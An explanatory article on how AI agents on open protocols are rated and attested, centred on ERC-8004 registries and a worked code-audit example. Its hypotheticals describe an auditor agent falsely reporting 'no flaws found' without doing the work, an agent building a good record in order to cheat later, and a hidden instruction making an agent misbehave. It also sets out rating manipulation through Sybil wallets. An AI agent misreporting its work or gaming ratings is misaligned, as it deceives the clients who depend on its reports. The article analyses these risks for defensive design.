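# Agent reputation and attestation on open protocols without ground truth

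## Why an agent's work often cannot be checked, and what reputation offers instead

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. It can call tools, spend money and hire other agents for parts of a job. On an open protocol, a shared set of rules that anyone can use without an operator's permission, an agent can find and pay another agent that its owner has never dealt with. To choose one, it can consult a registry, a public record that lists agents and stores or references what others have reported about them. These reports are attestations, meaning signed statements by one party about an agent, its work or the software it runs. A reputation score is a number that someone computes from such reports to predict how the agent will behave. Reports and scores are hard to get right because people often can't look up the ground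 truth, the fact that would settle whether a claim about an agent's work is correct.

Suppose a client agent needs an audit of a program that will handle payments. It finds an auditor agent in a registry, pays it 10 dollars, sends the code and gets back the reply "no flaws found". The auditor could have sent this reply after carefully reading every function and finding nothing, or without opening the file, keeping the money it would have spent on the work.

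Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of such programs contain a serious flaw, that a careful audit finds it 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, and that half of all auditors skip the work and report "no flaws found" anyway. That report from a careful auditor lowers the chance of a flaw from 30% to about 4% (0.03/0.73). From an auditor that skipped the work, it leaves the chance at 30%. A client that doesn't know which kind it hired can do no better than estimate the chance at about 19% (0.33/1.73).

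When an auditor reports a flaw, it can name the line and the input that triggers it, and the client can check the claim by running that input. A report of no flaws is much harder to check because there is no single input the client can run to confirm it.

### Four reasons why ground truth is missing

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, grades tasks by verifiability (how hard and costly it is to validate the result) and subjectivity (how far success is a matter of preference). Ground truth can be missing because a task is hard to verify or because success is subjective. It can also be missing because of who sees the result or when they see it.

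**Quality is subjective.** A task like designing a compelling logo may have no correct answer. Audits are partly subjective too, since competent reviewers will disagree about how serious a flaw is if it causes harm only when an administrator is careless. Tomašev and colleagues note that disagreements persist on subjective tasks even under precise rubrics. In these cases, the most anyone can hope to learn is what other clients would think of the work.

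**Checking takes as much work as the task itself.** To find out whether the auditor missed something, the client has to audit the code again or pay an auditor it trusts more, whom it could have hired in the first place. Tomašev and colleagues propose splitting a task until every piece can be checked with an available method, such as a unit test or a formal proof. This suits code that has to pass tests, but it works less well for the audit, because a flaw can lie in the interaction between two functions that are each fine alone. Splitting up the program therefore leaves out part of what the client was paying for.

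**Sometimes a client can see that work is faulty but cannot prove it to an outsider.** If an auditor's report describes last month's version of the code, the client sees this at once, but an outsider sees only a complaint and a denial. The client may be unable to publish the code to prove its case. Spagnolo and Dini, who write about procurement, describe such quality as observable to the parties but not verifiable by a third party such as a court, which is one reason contracts stay incomplete. Clients can also exploit outsiders' inability to check. Tomašev and colleagues list among the threats a client that reports false failures to drive a competitor out of the market.

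**The quality of the work becomes clear much later.** Months after the audit, a thief empties the program's account. By then, other clients have hired the same auditor. Tomašev and colleagues propose lowering the auditor's reputation retroactively, but this penalizes the auditor only if it still uses the same name.

Late evidence also tends to cover several agents' work at once. The theft shows that something failed, but not which of the perhaps four agents who worked on the program was at fault. Klos and La Poutré (2004) simulated a version of this problem in *Decentralized reputation-based trust for assessing agent reliability under aggregate feedback*. Their agents collect values from their neighbours, report them, and learn only what fraction $\pi$ of the whole report was right. Each agent then credits every neighbour whose value it used with $\pi$ of a success and $1-\pi$ of a failure,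 and does the reverse for neighbours it overruled. If four values in five were right, a neighbour whose value went into the report gets 0.8 of a success even if its value was the wrong one. These errors average out over many rounds, and in the simulations the scores tracked the agents' real abilities. But an audit client cannot count on the model's conditions, in which neighbours misperceive but never lie, and the feedback, though aggregated, is prompt and correct.

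The four reasons call for different remedies. If the only problem is expense, someone can pay for an occasional check. A contract can withhold part of the payment when the right answer will only be known later. Neither remedy helps when the question is a matter of taste.

### What a platform operator does

People are used to seller ratings on marketplaces such as eBay. These ratings depend on the company that runs the marketplace, though buyers see only the ratings. The company verifies who the sellers are, or at least where their bank accounts are. It sees the transactions, so it knows who bought something. It also settles disputes and expels cheats.

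Some agent systems also have operators. In SAGA, for example, a central provider enforces the rules. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), which proposes a trust protocol between agents, grants that this design is strong within one administrative domain but objects that it requires a trusted party, which an open network lacks.

Designers of open protocols replace the operator with three pieces of technology, and it is worth being exact about what each one does.

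A **public-key signature** uses two matching numbers, a private key that the holder keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The holder uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone can then use the public key to test whether the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The test fails if even one character has changed. It does not show who the holder is or whether the message is true.

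A **blockchain** is a shared record that lets people add entries but not remove them without others noticing. Many computers keep copies and follow the same rules for agreeing on which entries come next, so no single computer can change earlier entries.

A **smart contract** is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and runs as written whenever someone calls it. A client could lock the 10 dollars in a contract that pays the auditor once the client signs an approval. The contract can check the signature but not whether the audit was careful.

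These tools take over only part of the operator's work. They do not replace the identity check, because a new key is free and one party can hold thousands of them (Sybil identities). They partly replace the operator's view of the transactions. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists what such records can link: a claim of payment to a blockchain entry, a claim of service to a signed delivery receipt, and a validator's verdict to that validator's identity and deposit. It adds that none of this is meant to make trust unnecessary. In the audit, the records would show that 10 dollars moved and that a file arrived.

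An open protocol has no default way to settle disputes. Clients can turn to courts outside the protocol, and Bakos and Dellarocas, in *Cooperation Without Enforcement?*, compare litigation with online reputation as ways to assure quality. But to win a lawsuit, a client must find the defendant and prove a defect, and it can usually do neither when the dispute is over a 10-dollar audit between parties known only by their keys. Nobody can expel an agent from the protocol either, because a client can refuse to deal with a key but can't stop its owner from making another.

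The protocols agents use to communicate don't solve this problem. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two best-known ones, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), define how parties communicate but leave the application to decide whether to trust them. Website certificates authenticate a domain, not its owner's conduct. Even *ERC-8004*, an Ethereum standard written for agent registries, acknowledges that cryptography cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work.

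### The two jobs of reputation

Reputation can help a client tell good agents from bad ones, and it can give agents a reason to make an effort. Economists call the underlying problems adverse selection (bad agents hide among good ones) and moral hazard (a capable agent slacks because nobody is watching). The literature tends to study one at a time. *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) treats trust as a prediction of good service, and its trust model serves to distinguish good agents from bad ones, not directly to improve their behavior. *Reputation mechanism design in Online trading environments with pure moral hazard* (Dellarocas, 2005) assumes that everyone already knows the sellers' costs and abilities, and aims to induce sellers to make an effort as often as possible.

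The audit has both. Suppose every missed flaw eventually surfaces and every affected client then posts a bad report. Using the numbers above, a careful auditor misses a flaw in 3% of jobs (0.3 × 0.1), and one that skips the work misses one in 30%.

A clean record helps distinguish careful auditors from careless ones to the extent that careful auditors are more likely to produce it. Ten jobs without a bad report are $(0.97/0.70)^{10} \approx 26$ times as likely from an auditor that is always careful as from one that never is. A client that began at even odds should now be about 96% confident that the auditor is careful.

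For making future business depend on present conduct, let $c$ be what the auditor saves by skipping one job, $L$ the future profit it loses through one bad report, and $q_s$ and $q_c$ the chances of a bad report after a skipped and a careful audit. Careful work pays if

$$(q_s - q_c)\,L \ge c.$$

With a saving of 6 dollars and chances of 0.30 and 0.03, $L$ must be at least about 22 dollars, a modest amount equal to the profit on five or six careful audits at 4 dollars each. If only one client in ten reports, the minimum rises to 222 dollars.

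If clients post their reports on the day of delivery, no missed flaw has surfaced yet, so every report is favourable. A clean record is then equally likely from both kinds of auditor, and the client stays at even odds however many reports there are. In the formula, $q_s$ equals $q_c$, so the left side is zero and no amount of future business makes careful work worthwhile. Reputation fails at both jobs because the reports do not vary with the quality of the work. This can happen even when every client is honest, and bribes, grudges and fake clients can produce the same result.

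Such a market can also get stuck in a **Nash equilibrium**, a situation in which no participant gains by changing its own behaviour while the others keep theirs. If all auditors skip the work and all clients ignore the scores, a client that began to read scores would learn nothing from them, because all the auditors behave alike. An auditor that began to work carefully would take on more work without winning extra business. So nobody changes, although most of them would prefer a market with real audits. Equilibria of this kind also arise wherever someone pays raters for their reports, including in peer prediction, which pays a rater according to how its report relates to the reports of others.

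### From interaction to decision

Any reputation system runs through a chain of four links: interaction, report, score, decision. Information can go missing at each of them.

After the interaction, the client has a signal, which is whatever it privately observed about the work. In the audit, that may be only a prompt reply in good English. An auditor can influence the signal by choosing its jobs; Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The client, now the rater, then decides whether to report and what to say, which may differ from its signal. Someone combines the reports about the rated agent into a score and has to decide how much weight to give a report from a stranger. Finally, another client reads the score and decides whether to hire the agent.

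That last step depends on the client and the task as well as the score. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, the public history of an agent's reliability, from trust, a private threshold that a client sets for the task at hand. A score that is high enough for designing a logo may be too low for writing payment code. Klos and La Poutré likewise treat reputation as one source of trust among several, alongside the client's own dealings with the agent. The client's decision also affects the agent's future reputation, because only agents that someone hires can collect further reports. An agent with an unfairly bad score may never get the work that would produce evidence to correct it.

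### Reputation beside the other grounds for trust

A client may have other grounds for trusting an agent. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six ways agent protocols establish trust. The table applies them to the code audit.

| Basis | What the client relies on | In the code audit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's own description | A profile that offers "security audits" | Whether the description is true |
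| Brief | A credential from an issuer | A certificate from a security firm | Whether the issuer was careful, and whether the agent has changed since |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what ran | Evidence that a named scanner ran on this code | Whether the scanner is any good |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent can forfeit | 500 dollars in a smart contract | Who determines that a fault occurred |
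| Reputation | Reports from earlier clients | Ninety favourable reports | Whether the reports are honest and the clients real |
| Constraint | Limits on what the agent can do | Read-only access, no passwords | Whether the auditor missed a flaw |

Hu and Rong conclude that no single mechanism suffices. They want proof and stake to decide for high-impact actions, with reputation as an extra layer that influences ranking and the frequency of checks but never waives a safety requirement. They base this on an analysis of designs and earlier research, not on measurements. A later survey, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), gives reputation even less prominence. It sorts the ways of assuring that an agent is correct into a trusted operator, hardware attestation, cryptographic proof, economic games with deposits, and mixtures of these, with no separate category for reputation.

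Some of the distrust of reputation concerns language models. Reputation assumes that past behaviour predicts future behaviour, and Hu and Rong argue that this assumption is shaky when a hostile instruction hidden in the input can make a well-rated agent misbehave in the middle of a task. The owner can also put a different model behind the same name. Hu and Rong would therefore let old scores count for less over time and put an agent back on probation after a major update. An agent may also build a good record in order to cheat when a large enough job comes along.

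Still, Hu and Rong acknowledge that their preferred mechanisms have conditions. Proof needs a task that someone can specify and check, and stake needs a reliable way to determine fault. Both are missing when an auditor replies "no flaws found". Hu and Rong consider reputation useful where formal verification is impractical or judgement is subjective.

The recommended tiers show this tension. In T0, the lowest tier, which covers tasks such as public queries, reputation may guide the choice of agent but must not bar anyone. T1 allows small reversible payments and adds modest reputation thresholds and refundable deposits. In T2, for consequential actions, reputation may rank the eligible agents, but each transaction needs hardware attestation, a cryptographic proof or the agreement of several validators. T3, for critical and life-critical uses, combines every mechanism and adds human oversight.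 A 10-dollar audit of code that will hold customers' money belongs in T2 because of the harm it could do. Of T2's safeguards, only the agreement of several validators helps show whether the auditor missed something, but those validators are also auditors, and the client cannot observe how carefully they work either.

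## What an attestation records and what it proves

Suppose the client is pleased with its audit and wants to post a rating of 95 out of 100 for other clients to find. It can do so through ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard for agent registries. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the standard in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), an overview from the infrastructure company Alchemy. The standard consists of three smart contracts, the Identity, Reputation and Validation Registries. The first two have run on Ethereum's mainnet, the live network where transactions cost real money, since January 2026.

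### One audit, three registries

The auditor's owner first registers it with the Identity Registry, which creates a token with the next free number, say 512. This token is an NFT, a unique blockchain entry with one owner, who can transfer it to someone else. The token points to a registration file with the auditor's name, a description and the network addresses where clients can reach the auditor. The owner writes this file and can replace it at any time. Anyone can verify that the file belongs to token 512, but nobody has checked that a working auditor is at those addresses.

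The registry has stricter rules for the payment address. The owner needs a signature from the new wallet to change it, and the registry clears it when the token is transferred. CryptoSlate points out that this prevents an attacker from diverting an agent's payments while keeping its reputation.

The client finds token 512, sends its code, pays 10 dollars and gets back "no flaws found". The standard is designed to let the auditor request a check through the Validation Registry if it wants to offer more than the client's opinion. In Ethereum's later draft of the standard, the auditor's owner or operator (an address the owner has authorized to manage the token) submits a validator's address, a link to the work and a hash of the work. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The validator answers with a number from 0 to 100, which it can revise later.

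Since the auditor picks the validator, a score of 100 is only as credible as the validator's reputation. A participant on Ethereum's developer forum also pointed out that no shared identifier connects a validation request to the task that a client's feedback is about, so a reader can't tell whether the validator's 100 and the client's 95 refer to the same audit.

For now this is mostly theoretical, because the Validation Registry has no official mainnet deployment. In April 2026, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), a reference page from another infrastructure company, listed it only on four test networks, while a working group finished the procedure for hardware attestation. Xiong and colleagues found no mainnet deployment by 13 May, and Singh reported on 9 September that the developers had withdrawn it for rework. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, the documentation for one of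 the busiest networks for these agents, describes a protocol with just two contracts.

That leaves the Reputation Registry, where the client posts its 95.

### The record, field by field

Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026) documents the fields of a deployed feedback record. The table fills them in for the audit.

| Question | Field | In the code audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the rater? | clientAddress | The address that sent the transaction |
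| Which agent is it about? | agentId | 512 |
| What is the rating? | value, valueDecimals | 95, 0 |
| What does it measure? | tag1, tag2 | "quality", "audit" |
| Which service did the client use? | endpoint | The auditor's network address |
| What is the evidence? | feedbackURI | A link to a file describing the task and payment |
| Is the file unchanged? | feedbackHash | The file's hash |
| Which of this client's reviews is it? | feedbackIndex | 1 |

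The contract takes the client's address from the signed transaction instead of letting the client enter it, so nobody can post in the client's name without the client's private key.

The rating is a whole number divided by a power of ten:

$$\text{rating} = \frac{\text{value}}{10^{\text{valueDecimals}}}$$

An uptime of 99.77% is recorded as 9977 with two decimal places, and a trading loss of 3.2% as −32 with one. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide*, a copy of the standard's advice to developers, suggests the tag "starred" for quality on a scale of 0 to 100, with one star recorded as 20 and five stars as 100. But tags are free text, and raters can use the same tag for different scales.

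The attestation has no field for the task, though a client can describe it in the optional linked file. It also has no field for the software version, so if the auditor's owner switches to a cheaper model tomorrow, the 95 will still appear under token 512.

Xiong and colleagues report that the contract stores the value, its decimals, the tags and whether the client has revoked the record, but writes the endpoint, link and hash only to the event log. People and indexing services can read that log, but other smart contracts can't. A contract that pays bonuses to well-rated auditors could therefore read the 95 but not check whether there was any evidence for it.

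Only the address that posted a record can revoke it, and revoking adds a flag without deleting anything. Anyone can append a response, for example the auditor showing that it gave a refund. Quicknode's explorer, a website for browsing the registries, leaves revoked ratings out of its averages but lowers an agent's reliability score if clients often revoke. This seems a strange choice, since the agent can't control revocations, and a competitor could post praise and then withdraw it to lower the agent's score.

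Some early records show how little these fields guarantee. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 14645 shows a rating of 80 labeled "verified", which seems to mean only that the comment matches its hash. The comment praises how "they've standardized agent interactions" but mentions no task or payment. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) for agent 6888 is also labeled "verified" and shows a perfect 100, yet its comment complains that the project discloses too little to assess its credibility.

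A hash mismatch doesn't prove tampering either. The explorer marks a rating of 100 for agent 9382 "hash mismatch", but Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) shows that the comment is embedded in the blockchain record itself, so nobody can have edited it since. More likely, the rater computed the hash from a different form of the file, perhaps before compressing it.

### What the signature establishes

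The signature on a feedback record, like any public-key signature, establishes only the record's origin and integrity. The company that runs an explorer can't invent a review by the client, and the auditor can't change a 15 to a 95.

A rating of 95 could come from the real client, the auditor's second wallet, or a stranger who has never used the auditor, and all three would have valid signatures. The contract rejects ratings from the agent's owner and operators, but it can only compare addresses, so it accepts a rating from the second wallet. It also accepts the stranger's rating, because it doesn't require evidence of a transaction. Even the real client may be wrong, because it saw only the reply "no flaws found".

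*Attested Payment Authorization for Autonomous Agents* (Hawkins, 2026), a proposed internet standard, observes that a key authenticates a hacked or secretly modified agent just as well as an honest one. A thief who steals a client's key can post reviews in the client's name and revoke its old ones.

So a signature is most useful to a reader who already has some reason to trust the signer. SATI's guide gives the example of a monitoring service that regularly tests whether agents are online. Someone who trusts this service can read the records from its address and ignore the rest. Doing the same for audits would require a rater known to be good at judging them, and the signature doesn't help find one.

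### How the rules for raters changed

The first version of the standard, Ethereum's draft of August 2025, let only registered clients rate an auditor, and the auditor authorized each client when it accepted that client's task. The blockchain recorded only this authorization. The client kept the rating in its own file and linked to it from its public profile.

This was cheap, and it showed that the auditor had at least acknowledged the client. The auditor couldn't revoke the authorization. A member of the design team explained on the Ethereum forum that agents would otherwise do so after every bad review. But a client could later edit its file or take it offline. One objection in the same discussion was that the protocol was severely weakened without a hash or signature connecting the rating to the authorization. Smart contracts also couldn't read the ratings.

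Ethereum's later draft moved the rating onto the blockchain as a required number from 0 to 100, with optional tags and a link to a file with more detail, plus the file's hash. Clients no longer needed to register, but they had to present an authorization signed by the agent's owner or operator, with an expiry date and a limit on the number of reviews. Smart contracts could now average the ratings, and readers could use the hash to detect whether the file had been edited.

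The auditor still decided who could rate it. Under the draft, agents were supposed to sign an authorization for every client, but nothing forced them to. An auditor could take 10 dollars from a real client, refuse to sign, and sign fifty authorizations for its own wallets. According to the draft itself, authorization only partly reduces spam. Some developers on the Ethereum forum wanted to remove the requirement, arguing that it discouraged feedback without improving its quality.

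Clients no longer need the auditor's authorization to post feedback. Docs.rs' *erc8004 0.3.4*, the documentation for a software library that posts feedback to the deployed contract, lists no authorization among the inputs. The auditor can no longer block feedback from a client it has cheated, and raters can report response times or losses as well as scores out of 100. But the record no longer shows that the auditor ever accepted a job from the rater. The numbers also no longer share a scale, so a careless average could combine a quality rating of 95 with a response time of 560 milliseconds.

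Removing the requirement was probably right, since it stopped honest critics and barely hindered cheats. Making the authorization optional would have preserved some information, because readers could have given more weight to criticism from clients the auditor had acknowledged. Singh notes that the standard is still a draft, so the rules may change again. Xiong and colleagues measured what people did with the open version, and their results come later.

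### Agent cards, identifiers and credentials

Other formats record different things about an agent, and the main difference is who makes the statement.

| Record | Who issues it | What it contains | How it ends | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's operator | Skills, network address, login method | The operator edits or removes it | Whether the description is true |
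| Decentralized identifier | Whoever controls the identifier | Public keys and contact addresses | Depends on the type of identifier | Who holds the keys and how they behave |
| Verifiable credential | A third party, such as a security firm | Claims about the agent | It expires or the issuer revokes it | Whether the issuer checked carefully |
| ERC-8004 feedback | Any address except the agent's owner and operators | A number, tags, an optional file | The rater marks it as revoked | Whether the rater is genuine, independent and right |

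An **A2A agent card** is a file at a fixed location on the agent's web domain. If the auditor's card is at auditor.example, whoever published it presumably controls that domain. But in the August 2025 version of ERC-8004, anyone could register an agent under someone else's domain, so a registration didn't prove control of the domain it named. A participant on the Ethereum forum used the forum's own address as an example. A person who visited the site would see that there was no such agent, but the contract had no way to access the site.

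A **decentralized identifier** (DID) is a name that doesn't need a central registrar, in a format standardized by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). A DID such as did:web:auditor.example leads to a document with public keys, which the client can use to check that a message came from whoever controls that name. According to the Ethereum forum discussion, ERC-8004 doesn't simply use DIDs because its designers wanted names that a contract could look up on the blockchain. This excludes did:web, and storing the text of compatible DIDs would have added to the fees.

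A **verifiable credential**, also a W3C standard, is a signed statement that its subject can keep and show to others. For example, a security firm tests the auditor on a set of programs with known flaws and signs the statement "found 18 of 20". The auditor shows this to a client, who checks the firm's signature, the expiry date and whether the firm has revoked it. If the client trusts the firm, this is better evidence than an anonymous score of 95, because the firm had ground truth, though only for the twenty test programs.

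Since the agent holds its own credentials, it can also choose which ones to show. An auditor that failed three firms' tests and passed a fourth firm's will show only the pass. ERC-8004 feedback is public, so the auditor can't hide a bad review, but this reduces privacy. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* points out that anyone can list all the feedback a given client has left for an agent and study the pattern. If a client rates its security auditor after every job, the ratings reveal when its audits happen. ACTA also objects that someone who only wants to know whether an agent complies with local rules gets the agent's whole registration file, including its wallet address.

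### Hardware attestation

The records so far depend on someone's word. A trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area inside a processor, can provide evidence about which program ran. In the audit it would work like this:

1. The chip's manufacturer gives each processor a secret key and certifies the matching public key.
2. The processor loads the auditor's program into memory that the machine's owner cannot read or change, and computes a hash of the program.
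3. The program examines the client's code, writes its report and computes a hash of the two together.
4. The processor signs both hashes.
5. The client checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the hashes with those of the program it expected, the code it sent and the report it received.

If everything matches, the client knows that this program produced this report from this code, as long as the manufacturer is honest and nobody has broken the chip's protection. The client also has to know which program the hash belongs to, which usually means getting the program's source code and compiling it.

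Many agents send requests to a language model on another company's servers instead of running their own. The processor's attestation then covers only the program that sends the requests. A related technique, zkTLS, can show that data came from a particular web service. The client would then know that the reply came from the model company, but not which model the company had used.

In the earlier audit example, the chance of a flaw was 19% after an unknown auditor reported "no flaws found". Suppose a TEE proves that a particular scanner ran. If the scanner finds 90% of flaws, the chance falls to 4%. If it finds only 20%, the chance is about 26% (0.24/0.94), which is worse than with the unknown auditor, who might have been careful. A client should prefer the scanner only if it finds more than 45% of flaws. The attestation rules out an auditor who never opened the file, but to benefit from that,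 the client needs to know the scanner's success rate, which the attestation doesn't contain.

A developer from the company Sparsity warned on the Ethereum forum that checking a TEE's evidence inside a smart contract can exceed the blockchain's limit on computation, and recommended checking many pieces of evidence at once outside the blockchain.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof can provide similar evidence without a trusted chip. It lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing some of the numbers in it. When the computation is inference, in which a trained model turns an input into an output, the hidden numbers are usually the model's weights, the values it learned in training.

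The auditor first publishes a commitment $C$ to its weights $W$. This works like a hash, in that it fixes the weights without revealing them. The auditor then rewrites the model's calculation as a long list of additions and multiplications, runs it on the client's code $x$ and gets the report $y$. From the intermediate results it computes a short proof that it knows some $W$ for which

$$C = \text{commit}(W) \quad \text{and} \quad y = f(W, x),$$

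where $f$ is the model's calculation. The client needs only $C$, $x$, $y$ and the proof to check this. It doesn't have to run the model or see the weights, and an auditor that secretly used a smaller model could not produce a valid proof.

A proof can be valid even if the model or the prompt is bad. The input $x$ includes any instructions that the auditor adds to the client's code. If the auditor adds "answer that there are no flaws", the proof will still be valid, because the model did produce its output from that input. The client therefore has to see or specify the entire input.

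Cost is the other obstacle. In 2025 a member of the ERC-8004 design team wrote on the Ethereum forum that such proofs were not feasible for inference at scale, although another participant replied in a later Ethereum discussion that they already worked for smaller models. In September 2026 Singh still listed them as the most expensive form of assurance. The models that audit code best tend to be large, so these proofs are poorly suited to a 10-dollar job.

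### Payment proofs

A payment is much easier to prove. x402 is a protocol for paying over the web. When the client asks for an audit, the auditor's server replies with the web's status code 402 ("Payment Required"), a price and an address to pay. The client repeats the request with a signed payment of 10 dollars. The server, or a payment service called a facilitator, submits the payment to a blockchain, and the client gets its report.

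The client can then put the transaction's identifier in the file attached to its rating. A reader can look up the transaction and check that the money went from the rater's address to the auditor's payment address before the date of the review. Singh considers a review with such a receipt a much stronger signal than a bare score from an anonymous wallet, and expects serious users to filter for such reviews.

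The addresses don't always match, even for honest clients. A company may leave its money with a custodian, a regulated firm that holds the keys and signs payments on its behalf. One developer complained on the Ethereum forum that an agent's payment history then builds up under the custodian's key, and that the company loses it when it changes custodians. It can also be unclear what a payment was for. SATI's guide acknowledges that even specialized indexing services struggle to tell x402 payments from ordinary transfers, or to link them reliably to completed work.

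Filtering for receipts keeps out strangers who aren't willing to pay for an audit just to rate it. It is much weaker against the auditor itself, which can send 10 dollars from its second wallet to its first and attach the genuine receipt to a rating of 95. The auditor loses only the network fee and can reuse the money for the next review, whereas a marketplace with a 10% commission would take a dollar each time. The auditor may not even need to repeat the payment, because the contract never opens the attached file and so can't detect a receipt reused across several reviews.

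## How ratings become a score

The Reputation Registry stores the client's 95 and every other rating of auditor 512, but no overall score. To get one, a client calls getSummary with a list of raters and, optionally, tags to filter by. The function returns the plain average of the matching ratings, excluding revoked ones. Two clients with different lists can therefore get different scores for the same auditor.

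The standard warns that averaging everyone's ratings invites manipulation by Sybil identities, so the function rejects an empty list of raters. But a newcomer doesn't know which raters to list. The standard's designers expected services that rate the raters to solve this, but Xiong and colleagues found that none existed yet. Some companies skip the built-in average. Helixa, for example, computes its own "Cred Score" from 0 to 100 for agents on Base, but this helps only the clients that consult Helixa.

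There is no standard formula for turning ratings into a score. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) surveyed the systems in use or under discussion at the time and found that the literature was growing rapidly but had little coherence.

### Ratings on different scales

Suppose one client gives the auditor four stars out of five and records a 4, while another gives it 80 out of 100 and records an 80. Both clients have the same opinion of the auditor, but their ratings average 42, which suggests a poor score out of 100.

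Filtering by tag is supposed to prevent this. But Xiong and colleagues found 19 ratings on Ethereum under the tag "review" with a median of 4 and a mean of about 37, apparently because some raters used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. They propose a public list that gives each tag a unit, a permitted range and a direction, since a high number is good for quality but bad for response time. The contract would then reject values outside the range. Nuwa, a modified version of the registry, already limits all ratings to between 0 and 100.

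A common scale doesn't help when raters want different things. If half of a logo designer's clients love its style and give it 100, and half hate it and give it 0, its average is 50, the same as a designer everyone finds mediocre. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, warns that reputation systems treat differences in taste as differences in reliability. He suggests using only ratings from people with similar tastes, so the reader again has to choose the raters.

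### How to move an average

Say the auditor has $n$ ratings with mean $m$, and its owner wants a mean of $t$. The existing ratings add up to $nm$. If the owner adds one rating $x$ from a second wallet, the new mean is $(nm+x)/(n+1)$. Setting this equal to $t$ gives

$$x = (n+1)t - nm.$$

If an agent has 20 ratings averaging 70, one more rating of $x = 21 \times 90 - 20 \times 70 = 490$ raises its mean to 90. The deployed contract accepts this rating because it allows values up to $10^{38}$. A competitor can use the same formula to lower an agent's score. The most-rated agent that Xiong and colleagues found had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its mean to zero.

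A reader can prevent this by capping ratings at some value $v$, such as 100. The owner then needs $k$ ratings at the cap, where $(nm+kv)/(n+k)$ is at least $t$. Solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{n(t-m)}{v-t} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the example this is $20 \times 20/10 = 40$ ratings of 100. An auditor with only two ratings averaging 70 would need just four. Each costs only a network fee, which is a fraction of a cent on the cheaper networks.

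Lowering a good score takes fewer ratings. If the auditor has 20 ratings averaging 90, a competitor can bring the average below 70 with six ratings of 0, since $20 \times 90/26 \approx 69$.

### Medians, trimmed means and caps per rater

A more robust formula limits the influence of extreme ratings. The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted. A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the ratings at each end and averages the rest. Statisticians compare such formulas by their **breakdown point**, the smallest share of the ratings an attacker must control to move the result by any amount they choose. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because one unbounded rating is enough however many honest ones there are. The breakdown point is 20% for a mean that trims 20% at each end, and about 50% for the median.

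Suppose the auditor's 20 honest ratings are five 60s, ten 70s and five 80s. The table shows what happens when the auditor's owner adds false ratings.

| False ratings added | Mean | 20% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| One of 490 | 90 | 71 | 70 |
| 5 of 100 | 76 | 73 | 70 |
| 10 of 100 | 80 | 79 | 75 |
| 20 of 100 | 85 | 87 | 90 |
| 40 of 100 | 90 | 95 | 100 |

The median resists false ratings best when there are few of them, but it reaches 90 with 20 false ratings, while the mean needs 40. Once a reader has capped the ratings, the median therefore improves on the mean only against an attacker that can't match the number of honest raters.

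The median also hides failures that affect only a minority of clients. In the earlier example, 3% of the careful auditor's jobs and 30% of the careless auditor's eventually led to a bad report. If clients post 0 for a missed flaw and 100 otherwise, the means are 97 and 70, but both medians are 100. The 20% trimmed means are 100 and about 83. A formula that filters out a small group of liars can't avoid filtering out an equally small group of clients with real complaints. Xiong and colleagues recommend a median or trimmed mean as the registry's default, which seems better suited to response times than to audits, where failures are rare and costly.

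They also recommend limiting how much each rater can contribute, after finding that one client on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. If a reader counts only one rating per address, 40 ratings of 100 from the owner's second wallet raise the mean only from 70 to about 71. But if the owner spreads them over 40 wallets, the mean is 90 again.

### The Beta reputation score

An average also conceals how much evidence is behind it. One good report out of one and ninety out of ninety both give 100%. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, handle this by treating the chance $p$ of a good outcome as unknown. At first every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $r$ good and $s$ bad reports, the likelihood of each value is proportional to $p^r(1-p)^s$, a curve called a beta distribution. Its average is the score:

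$$\text{score} = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

An agent's score is the share of reports about it that are good, after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one. A new agent starts at 0.50, one good report raises it to 0.67, and ninety raise it to 0.99. An auditor with nine good reports and one bad one scores $10/12 \approx 0.83$.

Forty false good reports raise the score to $50/52 \approx 0.96$. They also make it look more certain, because the curve narrows as reports accumulate. Its standard deviation falls from about 0.10 to 0.03. That apparent certainty would mislead a client that sensibly demands more evidence before a bigger job. The calculation wrongly treats forty reports from one owner as independent.

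A report can be partly good and partly bad, so a rating of 95 out of 100 can count as 0.95 of a good report and 0.05 of a bad one. Jøsang and Ismail also allow reports on large transactions to carry more weight, so that an agent can't build its reputation on trivial jobs. On an open protocol, though, an agent's owner can fake large transactions by paying itself.

Even with honest raters, the score of 0.83 predicts only the next report, not whether the auditor will read the code.

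### Forgetting old reports

The basic Beta model assumes that an agent's chance of doing well never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. This is a poor assumption for an agent whose owner can replace the language model overnight. Jøsang and Ismail therefore multiply the old totals by a forgetting factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 whenever a new report arrives:

$$r \leftarrow \lambda r + r_{\text{new}}, \qquad s \leftarrow \lambda s + s_{\text{new}}.$$

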